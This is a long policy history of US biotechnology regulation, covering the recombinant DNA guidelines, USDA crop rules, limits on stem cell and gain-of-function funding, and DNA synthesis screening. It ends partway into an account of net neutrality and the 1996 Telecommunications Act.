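Encryption controls began under a weapons statute, but no statute obviously applied to laboratories when biologists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s. The first limits therefore came from the biologists themselves, then from the agency that funded them. Officials later regulated engineered drugs, pesticides and crops under laws Congress had passed for other purposes. Most of that arrangement remains, and the only regulatory scheme Congress has created specifically for engineered products covers food labels.

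### A moratorium and a funding condition

By 1973 researchers in California could cut a gene out of one organism and join it to DNA that bacteria would copy, a technique called recombinant DNA. Their usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a laboratory strain carrying a toxin gene or DNA from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off such experiments until they understood the hazards. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to write safety guidelines. This moratorium had no legal force, but no one is known to have broken it.

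In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that rose with the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, chiefly the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, so the meeting dealt almost entirely with accidents.

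NIH issued its Guidelines on 23 June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest viruses. They also banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment.

The Guidelines were a funding condition, so they bound only those who accepted government money. NIH could take grants away from scientists who broke the rules, as it did in 1981 to Martin Cline, a California doctor who had put altered bone marrow cells into two patients abroad without the required approval. Other federal agencies adopted the same terms for research they funded. A company spending its own money did not have to comply, and Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of the technique, had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two months before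 the Guidelines came out.

### The 1977 bills and the Cambridge ordinance

A committee of federal agencies looked for a law that would cover private laboratories. In March 1977 it reported that no existing statute or combination of statutes covered all recombinant DNA research, and it recommended a new one. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts proposed an independent commission to regulate the work and would have let states and cities set stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers of Florida wanted to give the job to the federal health department and limit stricter local rules. Both bills covered private companies.

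Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, Kennedy's in particular, and new evidence helped them. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, could not plausibly become an epidemic germ. Volunteers who swallowed it stopped excreting it within days. Stanley Cohen, the other inventor of recombinant DNA, then reported that living bacteria could join unrelated DNA by themselves, and opponents of the bills argued that laboratories were therefore doing nothing new. Critics pointed out that Cohen had given the bacteria the same cutting enzyme that laboratories used.

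Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September 1977. Rogers got a bill through committee in 1978, but it never reached the House floor. The new evidence gave members a respectable reason to drop the bills, but Kennedy and Rogers had also never agreed on who should regulate or whether cities could set stricter rules. NIH already supervised most of the research, so few legislators felt any urgency about the rest.

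Cambridge, Massachusetts, moved faster. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory there, and in July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued the Guidelines, the city council asked researchers to suspend the riskier work for three months. It appointed a review board made up mostly of people with no background in the science. After hearing months of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under additional safeguards. In February 1977 the council made the NIH Guidelines, with the added safeguards, binding on everyone in the city, including companies. This was the first American law on recombinant DNA, passed less than eight months after the council's first hearing. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

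NIH loosened the Guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated. In one experiment, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. NIH relaxed the containment levels in revisions that took effect in January 1979 and January 1980, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special approval. In 1982 its advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the Guidelines wholly voluntary. NIH could relax the rules by publishing a notice. If Congress had written the containment levels into a statute in 1977, changing them would have needed another act. This is the strongest case in the biotechnology record for a flexible instrument, but the evidence supported relaxing the rules, which the regulated scientists wanted, so NIH never had to tighten them against the scientists' wishes.

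### *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*

The revised Guidelines allowed the NIH director to waive the ban on releasing engineered organisms. In June 1983 he let University of California researchers spray potato plants with bacteria they had engineered to make frost form less easily on the leaves. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed genetic engineering, sued through his Foundation on Economic Trends. The suit relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions.

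A district judge stopped the test and barred NIH from approving any other release. In February 1985 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order stopping the test but lifted the ban on other approvals. NIH had covered the possibility that the bacteria would spread beyond the field in a single sentence, and the court held that it had to assess this properly before the test could go ahead. The court did not find that the experiment was dangerous. The researchers sprayed their plants in April 1987, almost four years after NIH approved the test.

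NIH had no power over a company that took no federal money, but EPA did under an older law, the federal pesticide statute. In 1984 EPA began to use that statute to require notice of small field tests of engineered microbes. It fined Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company developing the same kind of frost-preventing bacteria, after learning that the company had injected them into trees on its roof without permission.

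### The Coordinated Framework

In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. It divided engineered products among agencies according to what each product was for:

| Product | Agency | Main statute |
|---|---|---|
| Food and drugs | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938) |
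| Pesticides, including living ones | EPA | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (1947) |
| Other new microbes for industry | EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) |
| Plants and microbes that might harm plants | Department of Agriculture (USDA) | Plant Quarantine Act (1912) and Federal Plant Pest Act (1957) |
| Animal vaccines | USDA | Virus-Serum-Toxin Act (1913) |

In 1977, officials concluded that existing law was inadequate because no statute covered laboratory research well. By 1986 they were regulating products for sale, and Congress had long required approval for drugs and pesticides however companies made them. The Reagan administration held that gene splicing created no new kind of risk. It also wanted companies to have answers quickly, and a new law could have taken years and tied regulators to the techniques of the mid-1980s.

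The framework was a nonbinding policy statement, and the agencies still had to write rules under their own statutes, some of which took a long time. EPA did not finish its rules for crops that make their own insecticide until July 2001, when it issued *Regulations Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act for Plant-Incorporated Protectants* (2001). By then, farmers had been planting such crops for about five years, and EPA had been reviewing them one at a time.

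FDA wrote no binding rule for engineered crops. In May 1992 it announced that it would generally presume foods from engineered plants were as safe as other foods, so developers would not need approval before selling them. It invited companies to consult it voluntarily. A coalition of scientists, religious leaders and consumers sued in 1998, arguing that FDA had skipped public comment and environmental review and had overridden doubts among its own scientists.

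The coalition lost in *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (2000). Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly held that a nonbinding policy statement required neither public comment nor environmental review. She also found that FDA's leaders were entitled to disagree with their staff and that FDA could not require a label merely because shoppers wanted one. The policy's nonbinding status protected it in court but also meant that no company had to follow it. In January 2001 FDA proposed making notice mandatory, but it never finalized the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), FDA reaffirmed the voluntary process in February 2024.

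### The 1987 crop rule

USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) published its rule on engineered crops on 16 June 1987, a year after the framework. The agency's authority came from the plant pest statutes, which covered organisms that injure or infect plants, so it needed a reason to treat an engineered tomato as a possible pest. It found one in the usual engineering method, which used a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants to carry the new gene into the crop. The rule required a permit to move an engineered plant between states or plant it outdoors if any of its DNA came from a plant pest or was delivered by one.

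APHIS amended the rule six times before 2020. From 1993, developers of certain crops could simply notify the agency of a field trial. They could also petition for "nonregulated status" by showing that a plant was unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than the ordinary variety. Petitions led to lawsuits over environmental review. In 2005, APHIS cleared an alfalfa that tolerates weedkiller. A judge cancelled the decision in 2007, and APHIS cleared the crop again in 2011, after the case had reached the Supreme Court.

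Pest DNA was a weak indicator of pest risk from the start, and newer techniques let developers engineer plants without it. A company could shoot DNA into plant cells on tiny metal particles instead of using a bacterium. In 2011 APHIS told Scotts, a lawn-care company, that its weedkiller-tolerant bluegrass was outside the rule because nothing in it came from a pest. In 2016 it gave a similar answer about a mushroom whose DNA a researcher had edited to slow browning. When it replaced the rule, APHIS (2020) acknowledged that the old one covered plants that posed no pest risk and missed organisms that might.

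### Sixteen years to replace a rule

Congress had already given USDA a better tool in the Plant Protection Act of 2000, which merged the older statutes and widened the definition of a "noxious weed" to include plants that harm crops, livestock, public health or the environment. Its weed authority would have let APHIS assess whether an engineered plant was likely to spread and do damage, however the plant was made. In January 2004 APHIS announced that it was considering this approach, and in 2005 USDA's inspector general urged it to follow through. In 2006, traces of an unapproved engineered rice turned up in the commercial supply. In 2008 Congress ordered APHIS to act on the lessons it had drawn from that and similar episodes, but largely let the agency decide how.

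APHIS proposed a new rule in October 2008 that would have used the weed authority. It received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal more than six years later. On 19 January 2017, the last full day of the Obama presidency, it proposed another rule, which would have assessed weed risk while exempting plants that breeders could have produced conventionally. That proposal received only 203 comments. The Trump administration withdrew it that November in a one-page notice, citing concerns that it would hinder innovation.

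The third attempt, proposed in June 2019, became the SECURE (Sustainable, Ecological, Consistent, Uniform, Responsible, Efficient) rule of May 2020. It kept the exemption for changes that conventional breeding could achieve and dropped the use of weed authority. It also exempted any new plant that combined a crop, a trait and a biological mechanism APHIS had already found harmless. Developers could decide that a plant was exempt or ask APHIS to confirm it. Other plants went through a quicker review. USDA reported that reviews under the new process took about 41 days on average.

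| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Framework to first crop rule | June 1986 – June 1987 | 1 year |
| Notice of possible changes to first proposal | January 2004 – October 2008 | 4 years 9 months |
| First proposal to its withdrawal | October 2008 – March 2015 | 6 years 5 months |
| Withdrawal to second proposal | March 2015 – January 2017 | 1 year 10 months |
| Second proposal to its withdrawal | January – November 2017 | 10 months |
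| Withdrawal to third proposal | November 2017 – June 2019 | 1 year 7 months |
| Third proposal to SECURE rule | June 2019 – May 2020 | 11 months |
| SECURE rule to vacatur | May 2020 – December 2024 | 4 years 6 months |

The last comment-and-revision cycle took only eleven months. Two abandoned proposals and the gaps around them accounted for nearly all of the sixteen years.

### The court cancels the SECURE rule

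Farm, food-safety and environmental groups sued in July 2021. On 2 December 2024, Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California vacated the whole rule in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024). He rejected the groups' argument that the 2000 act obliged APHIS to use its weed authority on engineered crops. Under the act, the secretary "may" restrict weeds, a clear grant of discretion that courts must still respect after *Loper Bright*. He also rejected their claim that the rule violated the 2008 law by reducing oversight. Congress had told USDA to "improve" its management, which did not necessarily require more oversight.

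APHIS lost because it had not adequately explained its decisions, and a fuller explanation might have saved the rule. In 2017 it had written at length that its existing weed rules could not catch a dangerous engineered plant unless the ordinary form of the plant was also a listed weed. In 2020 it wrote that those rules had "functioned well over the years", without addressing any of its earlier objections. It defended the exemption for conventional breeding with a 1989 scientific report and ignored a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study, also in its files, which had concluded that conventionally bred crops should not be assumed safe. Donato held that both failures were arbitrary. He upheld the exemption for familiar combinations of crop and trait, even though the 2002 study also weighed against it, because APHIS had acknowledged the study and explained why thirty years of reviews had led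 it to a different view.

The government's lawyers asked the judge, in a single sentence, to cancel only the faulty parts, but did not explain how that would work for the weed problem. The seed and biotechnology trade associations that had joined the case warned of disruption but offered no evidence of it. Donato still limited the order to the future, because developers had already relied on the rule for at least 99 exempt plants. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later dismissed the remaining endangered-species and environmental-review claims as moot.

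The 1987 rule, as amended up to 2005, came back into legal effect the same day. The old procedures restarted in stages, from permits on 8 January 2025 to petitions on 3 March, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. On 16 June 2025, APHIS (2025) put the old text back into the Code of Federal Regulations. More than 200 crops had gone through the SECURE process and would not need another review, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update*.

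The plaintiffs had sued for more oversight and got it for some plants but not others. Under SECURE, a gene-edited crop with no pest DNA needed an exemption or a review, but the old rule generally does not cover such a crop.

### What applies in December 2026

The restored rule is still in force. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 APHIS asked for comments on a petition from Pioneer, a seed company, for a corn that makes an insecticidal protein. But officials have changed how the rule works. According to Mondaq's *APHIS Deregulates Corn Developed Using Genetic Engineering to Resist Certain Pests*, APHIS announced in July 2025 that it would stop preparing environmental analyses, the documents at issue in the alfalfa case, for petitions.

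USDA is trying two further changes. One is an interim final rule, which the White House received for review on 8 June 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026), USDA planned to exempt plants that EPA already regulates and products like those USDA has cleared before. The first exemption seems meant for plants like Pioneer's new corn. A challenger could argue that USDA lacked good cause to act without prior public comment.

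The other is a broader rethink. In May 2026, USDA asked in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) whether APHIS should stop distinguishing engineered organisms from others and regulate both under its general plant pest rules. In June it extended the deadline for replies. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, argues in *SECURE Rule Vacature Creates Opportunity for USDA* that the department should use this opportunity to write rules based on each product's risk. In its reply, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the Weed Science Society of America urged USDA to keep the separate rules until APHIS has an equally rigorous replacement.

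None of USDA's eight questions mentions noxious weeds. APHIS lost in court in 2024 partly because it had dropped that subject without explaining why, so it will need a fuller explanation if it wants the next rule to survive a legal challenge.

### Two explanations for forty years

The Coordinated Framework has outlasted six presidents and now operates under a seventh. Its supporters attribute this to the statutes it relies on and the freedom they left to agencies. White House officials updated the framework in 1992 and 2017 without going to Congress. President Trump in 2019 and President Biden in 2022 each ordered agencies to modernise their biotechnology rules, but neither proposed replacing the framework. When Judge Donato cancelled the SECURE rule, crops remained regulated under the older rule and the statute behind it, a fallback that an executive order alone would not have provided.

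Critics reply that agencies kept the framework going by forcing new products into categories that did not suit them. FDA reviewed a fast-growing engineered salmon under its rules for animal drugs, treating the inserted DNA as the drug, and took about twenty years to approve it. The 1987 crop rule had little support on either side. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected when SECURE narrowed it, while corn growers welcomed SECURE and hoped for further narrowing. Every administration since George W. Bush's has tried to replace the 1987 rule or has defended its replacement in court.

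Each explanation is right about a different part of the system. The division of work among agencies has lasted because it suits the agencies and industry reasonably well. The crop rule has lasted because it proved so difficult to replace, so its age is poor evidence that anyone thinks it works. The rule's poor fit would have done much more harm had the products been dangerous, but in 2016 the National Academies found no persuasive evidence that engineered foods on the market were riskier to health than conventional ones. The rule mostly cost time and money, both for developers and for some farmers whose crops picked up engineered genes.

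The method also depended on existing laws that happened to cover the new products. Congress had required approval for new drugs since 1938, and that requirement applied to genetically engineered drugs too. Companies that build frontier AI models face no comparable federal licensing law, apart from export controls.

### The 2016 food-disclosure law

Congress eventually passed a statute for genetically engineered food, under pressure from a Vermont law. That law, enacted in May 2014, required labels on food made with genetic engineering from 1 July 2016. Food companies sued but failed to get it suspended. They feared having to meet a different labelling law in each state, and several large companies began labelling nationwide. A bill that would have blocked state laws and left disclosure voluntary passed the House in 2015 but failed in the Senate in March 2016, 48 votes to 49.

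The compromise traded preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, for a mandatory national label. The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard passed the Senate 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it on 29 July 2016. It immediately displaced Vermont's law, which had taken effect four weeks earlier. Congress gave USDA two years to write the details of the federal requirement, and USDA took almost five months longer. Manufacturers did not have to comply until January 2022, five years and five months after the signing.

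The requirement was also weak. A company could use a scannable code instead of words, and Congress gave USDA no power to recall food that lacked the label. USDA did not require disclosure for highly refined ingredients such as sugar and oil if tests could find no modified DNA in them, which left out many products shoppers were asking about. Retailers and food-safety groups challenged the rule, and in October 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that USDA had misread the statute on refined foods. The groups could make that argument because Congress had written a disclosure duty into law, whereas the people who sued FDA over its 1992 policy had no such duty to enforce.

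## Stem cells and dangerous pathogens: policy by funding condition, 2001–2026

Since NIH issued its Guidelines for genetic engineering, presidents have used funding conditions to settle more contested questions about research, because they have no quicker instrument. Congress gives NIH large sums and lets it choose most of the projects. The president directs NIH, and grant terms need no notice and comment, so he can announce at any time that a type of experiment no longer qualifies for funding. NIH then writes the limit into the terms of its awards. A university accepts those terms when it draws the money, and NIH can stop paying if the university breaks them. The terms do not bind a company that pays for its own experiments.

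### The Dickey-Wicker rider and the August 2001 limit

In November 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, reported that he had grown stem cells from human embryos. These cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body, and researchers hoped to use them to repair damaged tissue. Extracting them destroys an embryo about five days old, and many Americans regard that as killing a human being.

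Thomson had used private money because Congress had already forbidden NIH to pay for such work. In January 1996 Congress attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the annual law that funds the health department. The amendment bars federal money for research "in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed" and for creating human embryos for research. It expires with each year's spending law, and Congress has renewed it every time.

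In January 1999 the health department's chief lawyer concluded that the rider did not cover work on cells that someone else had extracted with private money, because stem cells are not embryos. NIH wrote guidelines on that basis in August 2000 but had made no grants under them when President George W. Bush took office. On 9 August 2001 Bush announced in a televised speech, without signing an executive order, that federal money could support research only on stem cell lines that existed by that evening. A line is a self-renewing colony of cells from a single embryo. Bush said more than 60 lines existed, and NIH eventually listed 78, but researchers could obtain only about 21 of them.

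Scientists could still make new lines with nonfederal money. A Harvard group announced 17 of them in 2004, and that November California voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research, although lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007. But no laboratory could use a microscope bought with an NIH grant on the new lines, so universities that worked on both old and new lines had to duplicate equipment and keep separate accounts. Furman, Murray and Stern, in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), estimated from citation records that American output in the field was 35 to 40 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003. Researchers at elite universities, and those with foreign partners, led the recovery, which suggests that the limit most hurt scientists without other funding.

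### Two vetoes and Executive Order 13505

Congress passed two bills to replace the limit Bush had set in a speech, but he vetoed both and the limit stayed in place. The first, the Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act, would have let NIH fund work on any line derived from surplus fertility-clinic embryos that patients had donated with consent. It passed the House 238–194 in 2005 and the Senate 63–37 in July 2006. Bush vetoed it the day after the Senate vote, the first veto of his presidency, and the House fell 51 votes short of overriding him. A similar bill passed the Senate 63–34 and the House 247–176 in 2007, and he vetoed that one too.

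President Obama revoked Bush's funding limit on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office. His Executive Order 13505 gave NIH 120 days to write new guidelines. NIH published a draft, received about 49,000 comments and finished the guidelines on 7 July, the last day allowed. It approved the first 13 new lines on 2 December, almost nine months after the order. Bush's limit had applied as soon as he announced it, but lifting a limit on funding takes longer because officials must first decide what qualifies and then review applications.

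### *Sherley v. Sebelius*

James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who worked on adult stem cells and opposed research on embryos, sued in August 2009. Judge Royce Lamberth dismissed the case because he thought they had suffered no injury. An appeals court reinstated it in June 2010, reasoning that new grants for embryonic work would make the two scientists compete harder for the same money.

On 23 August 2010 Lamberth ordered NIH to stop funding research on embryonic stem cells. In his view the Dickey-Wicker rider plainly covered all such research, because the cells can be obtained only by destroying an embryo. On that reading, even the work Bush had allowed was probably illegal.

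NIH stopped reviewing about 50 applications and said it could not renew 22 grants, worth $54 million, that were due for their next payment in September. Scientists who had already received that year's money, about $131 million across 199 grants, could keep spending it. The injunction halted payments for only 17 days, until the appeals court suspended it on 9 September, but researchers were unsure for much longer whether the money would last. Aaron Levine of Georgia Tech surveyed about 370 stem cell scientists that autumn. Most of those who used embryonic cells, and some who did not, reported that the uncertainty had hurt their work.

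In April 2011 the appeals court threw out the injunction by two votes to one. The majority thought the rider's present-tense phrase "are destroyed" could reasonably cover only the research project that destroys the embryos, so it accepted NIH's reading under *Chevron* deference. It also noted that Congress had kept renewing the rider while knowing how the health department read it. Lamberth then ruled for the government, the appeals court affirmed in August 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 7 January 2013. *Loper Bright* has since ended *Chevron* deference, but the *Sherley* ruling still stands.

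The 2012 decision also helps presidents who govern by funding condition. NIH had disregarded about 30,000 comments on its draft that objected to any funding for embryonic stem cell research. The court allowed this because the president had already decided that question in his order and NIH had to carry it out.

Executive Order 13505 survived the first Trump administration, but NIH can narrow its funding without the president revoking the order. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes for researchers, NIH announced on 23 January 2026 that it had paused reviews of new embryonic stem cell lines while it assessed alternative technologies. Researchers can still use previously approved lines. The day before, NIH had stopped funding research on fetal tissue from elective abortions.

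### The 2014 pause and the 2017 review framework

In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. This was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger ability. Its defenders wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, while critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic.

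No statute prohibited such experiments. In 2012 and 2014 the government told funding agencies and universities to watch for work that others could misuse. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and bird flu samples. On 17 October the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more deadly. It also asked everyone already doing such work, with or without federal money, to stop voluntarily.

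NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten proceed. The pause lasted more than three years. The White House published guidance for a replacement on 9 January 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office, and the health department adopted a framework that December. Under the framework, a department committee was to review any proposal likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen before NIH funded it. NIH staff decided which proposals to send, and they sent only a handful over the next several years.

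On 6 May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that combined the 2012, 2014 and 2017 arrangements into a single system. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, which gave universities a year to prepare.

### Executive Order 14292

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a new policy, and ordered them to revise or replace the 2024 policy, which was about to take effect. In principle he could do this with one signature because the 2024 policy was a condition on grants. The replacements took much longer than he had allowed.

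| Instruction in the order | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revise or replace the rules on screening DNA orders | 3 August 2025 | New policy on 5 November 2026 |
| Revise or replace the 2024 pathogen policy | 2 September 2025 | New policy on 20 July 2026 |
| Plan controls on privately funded research and propose any legislation needed | 1 November 2025 | Working group still to "explore" options in July 2026 |

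NIH asked grantees to identify affected work, and paused 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics of the pause pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, which makes it an odd focus for a policy against engineered pandemics.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces all four earlier pathogen policies. Those mostly covered listed organisms or ones that might cause a pandemic, while the new policy covers any biological agent and sorts experiments by outcome. It lists seven outcomes of concern, including making an agent more harmful or easier to transmit, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Federal money may not support an experiment that aims to produce one of these outcomes, or has a substantial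 risk of doing so, if the experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". An experiment that only might produce one can receive federal money after review by a single independent body. Purely computational work is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country or institution on a list of concern.

A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the work could meet the definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the university analyse its risks and benefits.
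2. If the agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan for altering the experiment so that it never crosses the line.
3. The independent body makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days, and the agency decides.
4. If the work later appears to cross the line, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

Violators can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Each award will also include a statement that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, so a university that gives false assurances can be sued under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

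The policy extends somewhat beyond federally funded experiments. A university with any federal life-science funding must also report potentially dangerous work it funds from other sources. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, with a hint that failing to do so could count against them if they later apply for funding. Officials conceded in a footnote that stopping this research nationwide would take "additional statutory action". A narrower 2002 statute requires private laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, to register and follow federal safety rules. A company that works with an unlisted organism has no comparable duty.

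Scientists disagree about where the new policy draws the line. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Specialists quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) warned that restricting well-regulated work could leave the country less ready for outbreaks. The main difficulty is that the ban depends on predicting an experiment's result, when scientists often run experiments because they cannot predict what will happen.

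As of December 2026, the July policy governs federally funded work, but its review system is unfinished. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the independent body exists. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, 17 November. NIH had not published its guidance as of 16 November, and the projects it flagged in 2025 remain paused until it does.

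Grantees who lose funding have uncertain remedies. NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants, worth at least $3.2 billion, between March and June 2025 as part of a broader round of cuts, and judges ordered it to reverse some of the terminations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. That August the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let NIH keep withholding the money in one group of cases. The majority thought that claims for grant money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but ordinarily can't order an agency to restore a grant.

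### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order DNA online from companies that make the sequence and mail it, so someone who wanted a dangerous virus might be able to buy its genome in pieces without obtaining a sample. In 2002, scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written software that compares orders with known pathogens, and in 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance on using it.

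The first federal screening requirement came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered the subject because AI might help people design dangerous organisms. The order directed the White House science office to write a screening framework, published on 29 April 2024. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024), a guide for laboratories, agencies would require grantees from 26 April 2025 to buy only from suppliers that declared themselves compliant with it.

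President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. The framework survived because it was a separate document that agencies applied through their own grant terms, and the requirement began on schedule. Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took eighteen months. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) complained to the science office that more than 400 days had passed without any sign of a new framework. NIH kept its version of the 2024 requirement throughout, so its grantees were still bound by it, but suppliers had to decide how much to invest in a system that the government had promised to change.

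The new policy replaces suppliers' own declarations with outside checks. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, to a screener that NIST has verified. They must also confirm who the customer is, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. The health department will publish a list of qualifying suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the CITI Program, a research-training provider. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. NIH grantees must start buying DNA from listed suppliers by 13 July 2027 and machines by 11 October 2027, and NIH's 2024 requirements apply in the meantime.

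*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on reporting by *Science*, describes how several biologists welcomed the change but pointed to gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that a buyer could order fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned about the machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but are not required to. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have the money to do its part in time.

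A larger gap is that privately funded buyers can still use any supplier. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, argues that a firm selling only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Firms that screen therefore compete against cheaper ones that don't, which helps explain why major American DNA manufacturers want Congress to require it. These manufacturers want a statute that regulates the whole market, including themselves, whereas software companies in the 1990s wanted one to free them from export controls.

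In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that asked for screening to be required by law, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter. A year earlier, *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had argued that only a statute would prevent "policy whiplash" between administrations. It also recommended that Congress create a process for updating the technical standards without new legislation.

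Congress has not passed any of the bills, including the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a newer one by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would require every company selling to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) sees rare agreement between industry and both parties but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to suit themselves.

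Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are pending, and both will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's staff want sponsors to merge the bills, pass the result early in the next Congress, and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Even on that timetable, a supplier with no federally funded customers would probably not have to screen orders until 2028.

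## Net neutrality: agency rules without a new statute, 2002–2025

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to regulate broadband under a statute that Congress had last overhauled in 1996. The FCC has five members, no more than three of them from one party, and the president chooses the chair, so its majority usually changes with the White House. Between 2002 and 2024, the FCC reversed its reading of the statute three times, although Congress did not change the text.

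Net neutrality is the principle that a company selling internet access should treat all lawful traffic alike. In practice, this meant banning providers from blocking a website or app, slowing it down, or taking payment to speed it up. Supporters feared that a cable company would favour its own video service over Netflix, or charge start-ups for a fast lane. Opponents replied that providers rarely did such things, that antitrust law could deal with those that did, and that treating providers like telephone companies would discourage them from building networks.

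### Two definitions from 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines two kinds of service. A "telecommunications service", sold to the public, transmits whatever information the customer chooses "without change in the form or content", as a telephone line does. An "information service" offers a "capability" for acquiring, storing, retrieving or processing information via telecommunications. Companies that sell telecommunications services are common carriers under Title II of the Communications Act, so they must serve customers on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and the FCC can regulate their prices. The FCC has little power over information services. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the FCC learned through years of litigation that it could impose net neutrality only if broadband was a telecommunications service.

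Broadband has features of both. It carries data that the customer chooses, but the provider also does some computing. For example, it usually runs a directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address, and it may store copies of popular pages nearby so that they load faster. A lawyer can describe broadband as a transmission service with some computing added, or as a computing service that includes transmission.

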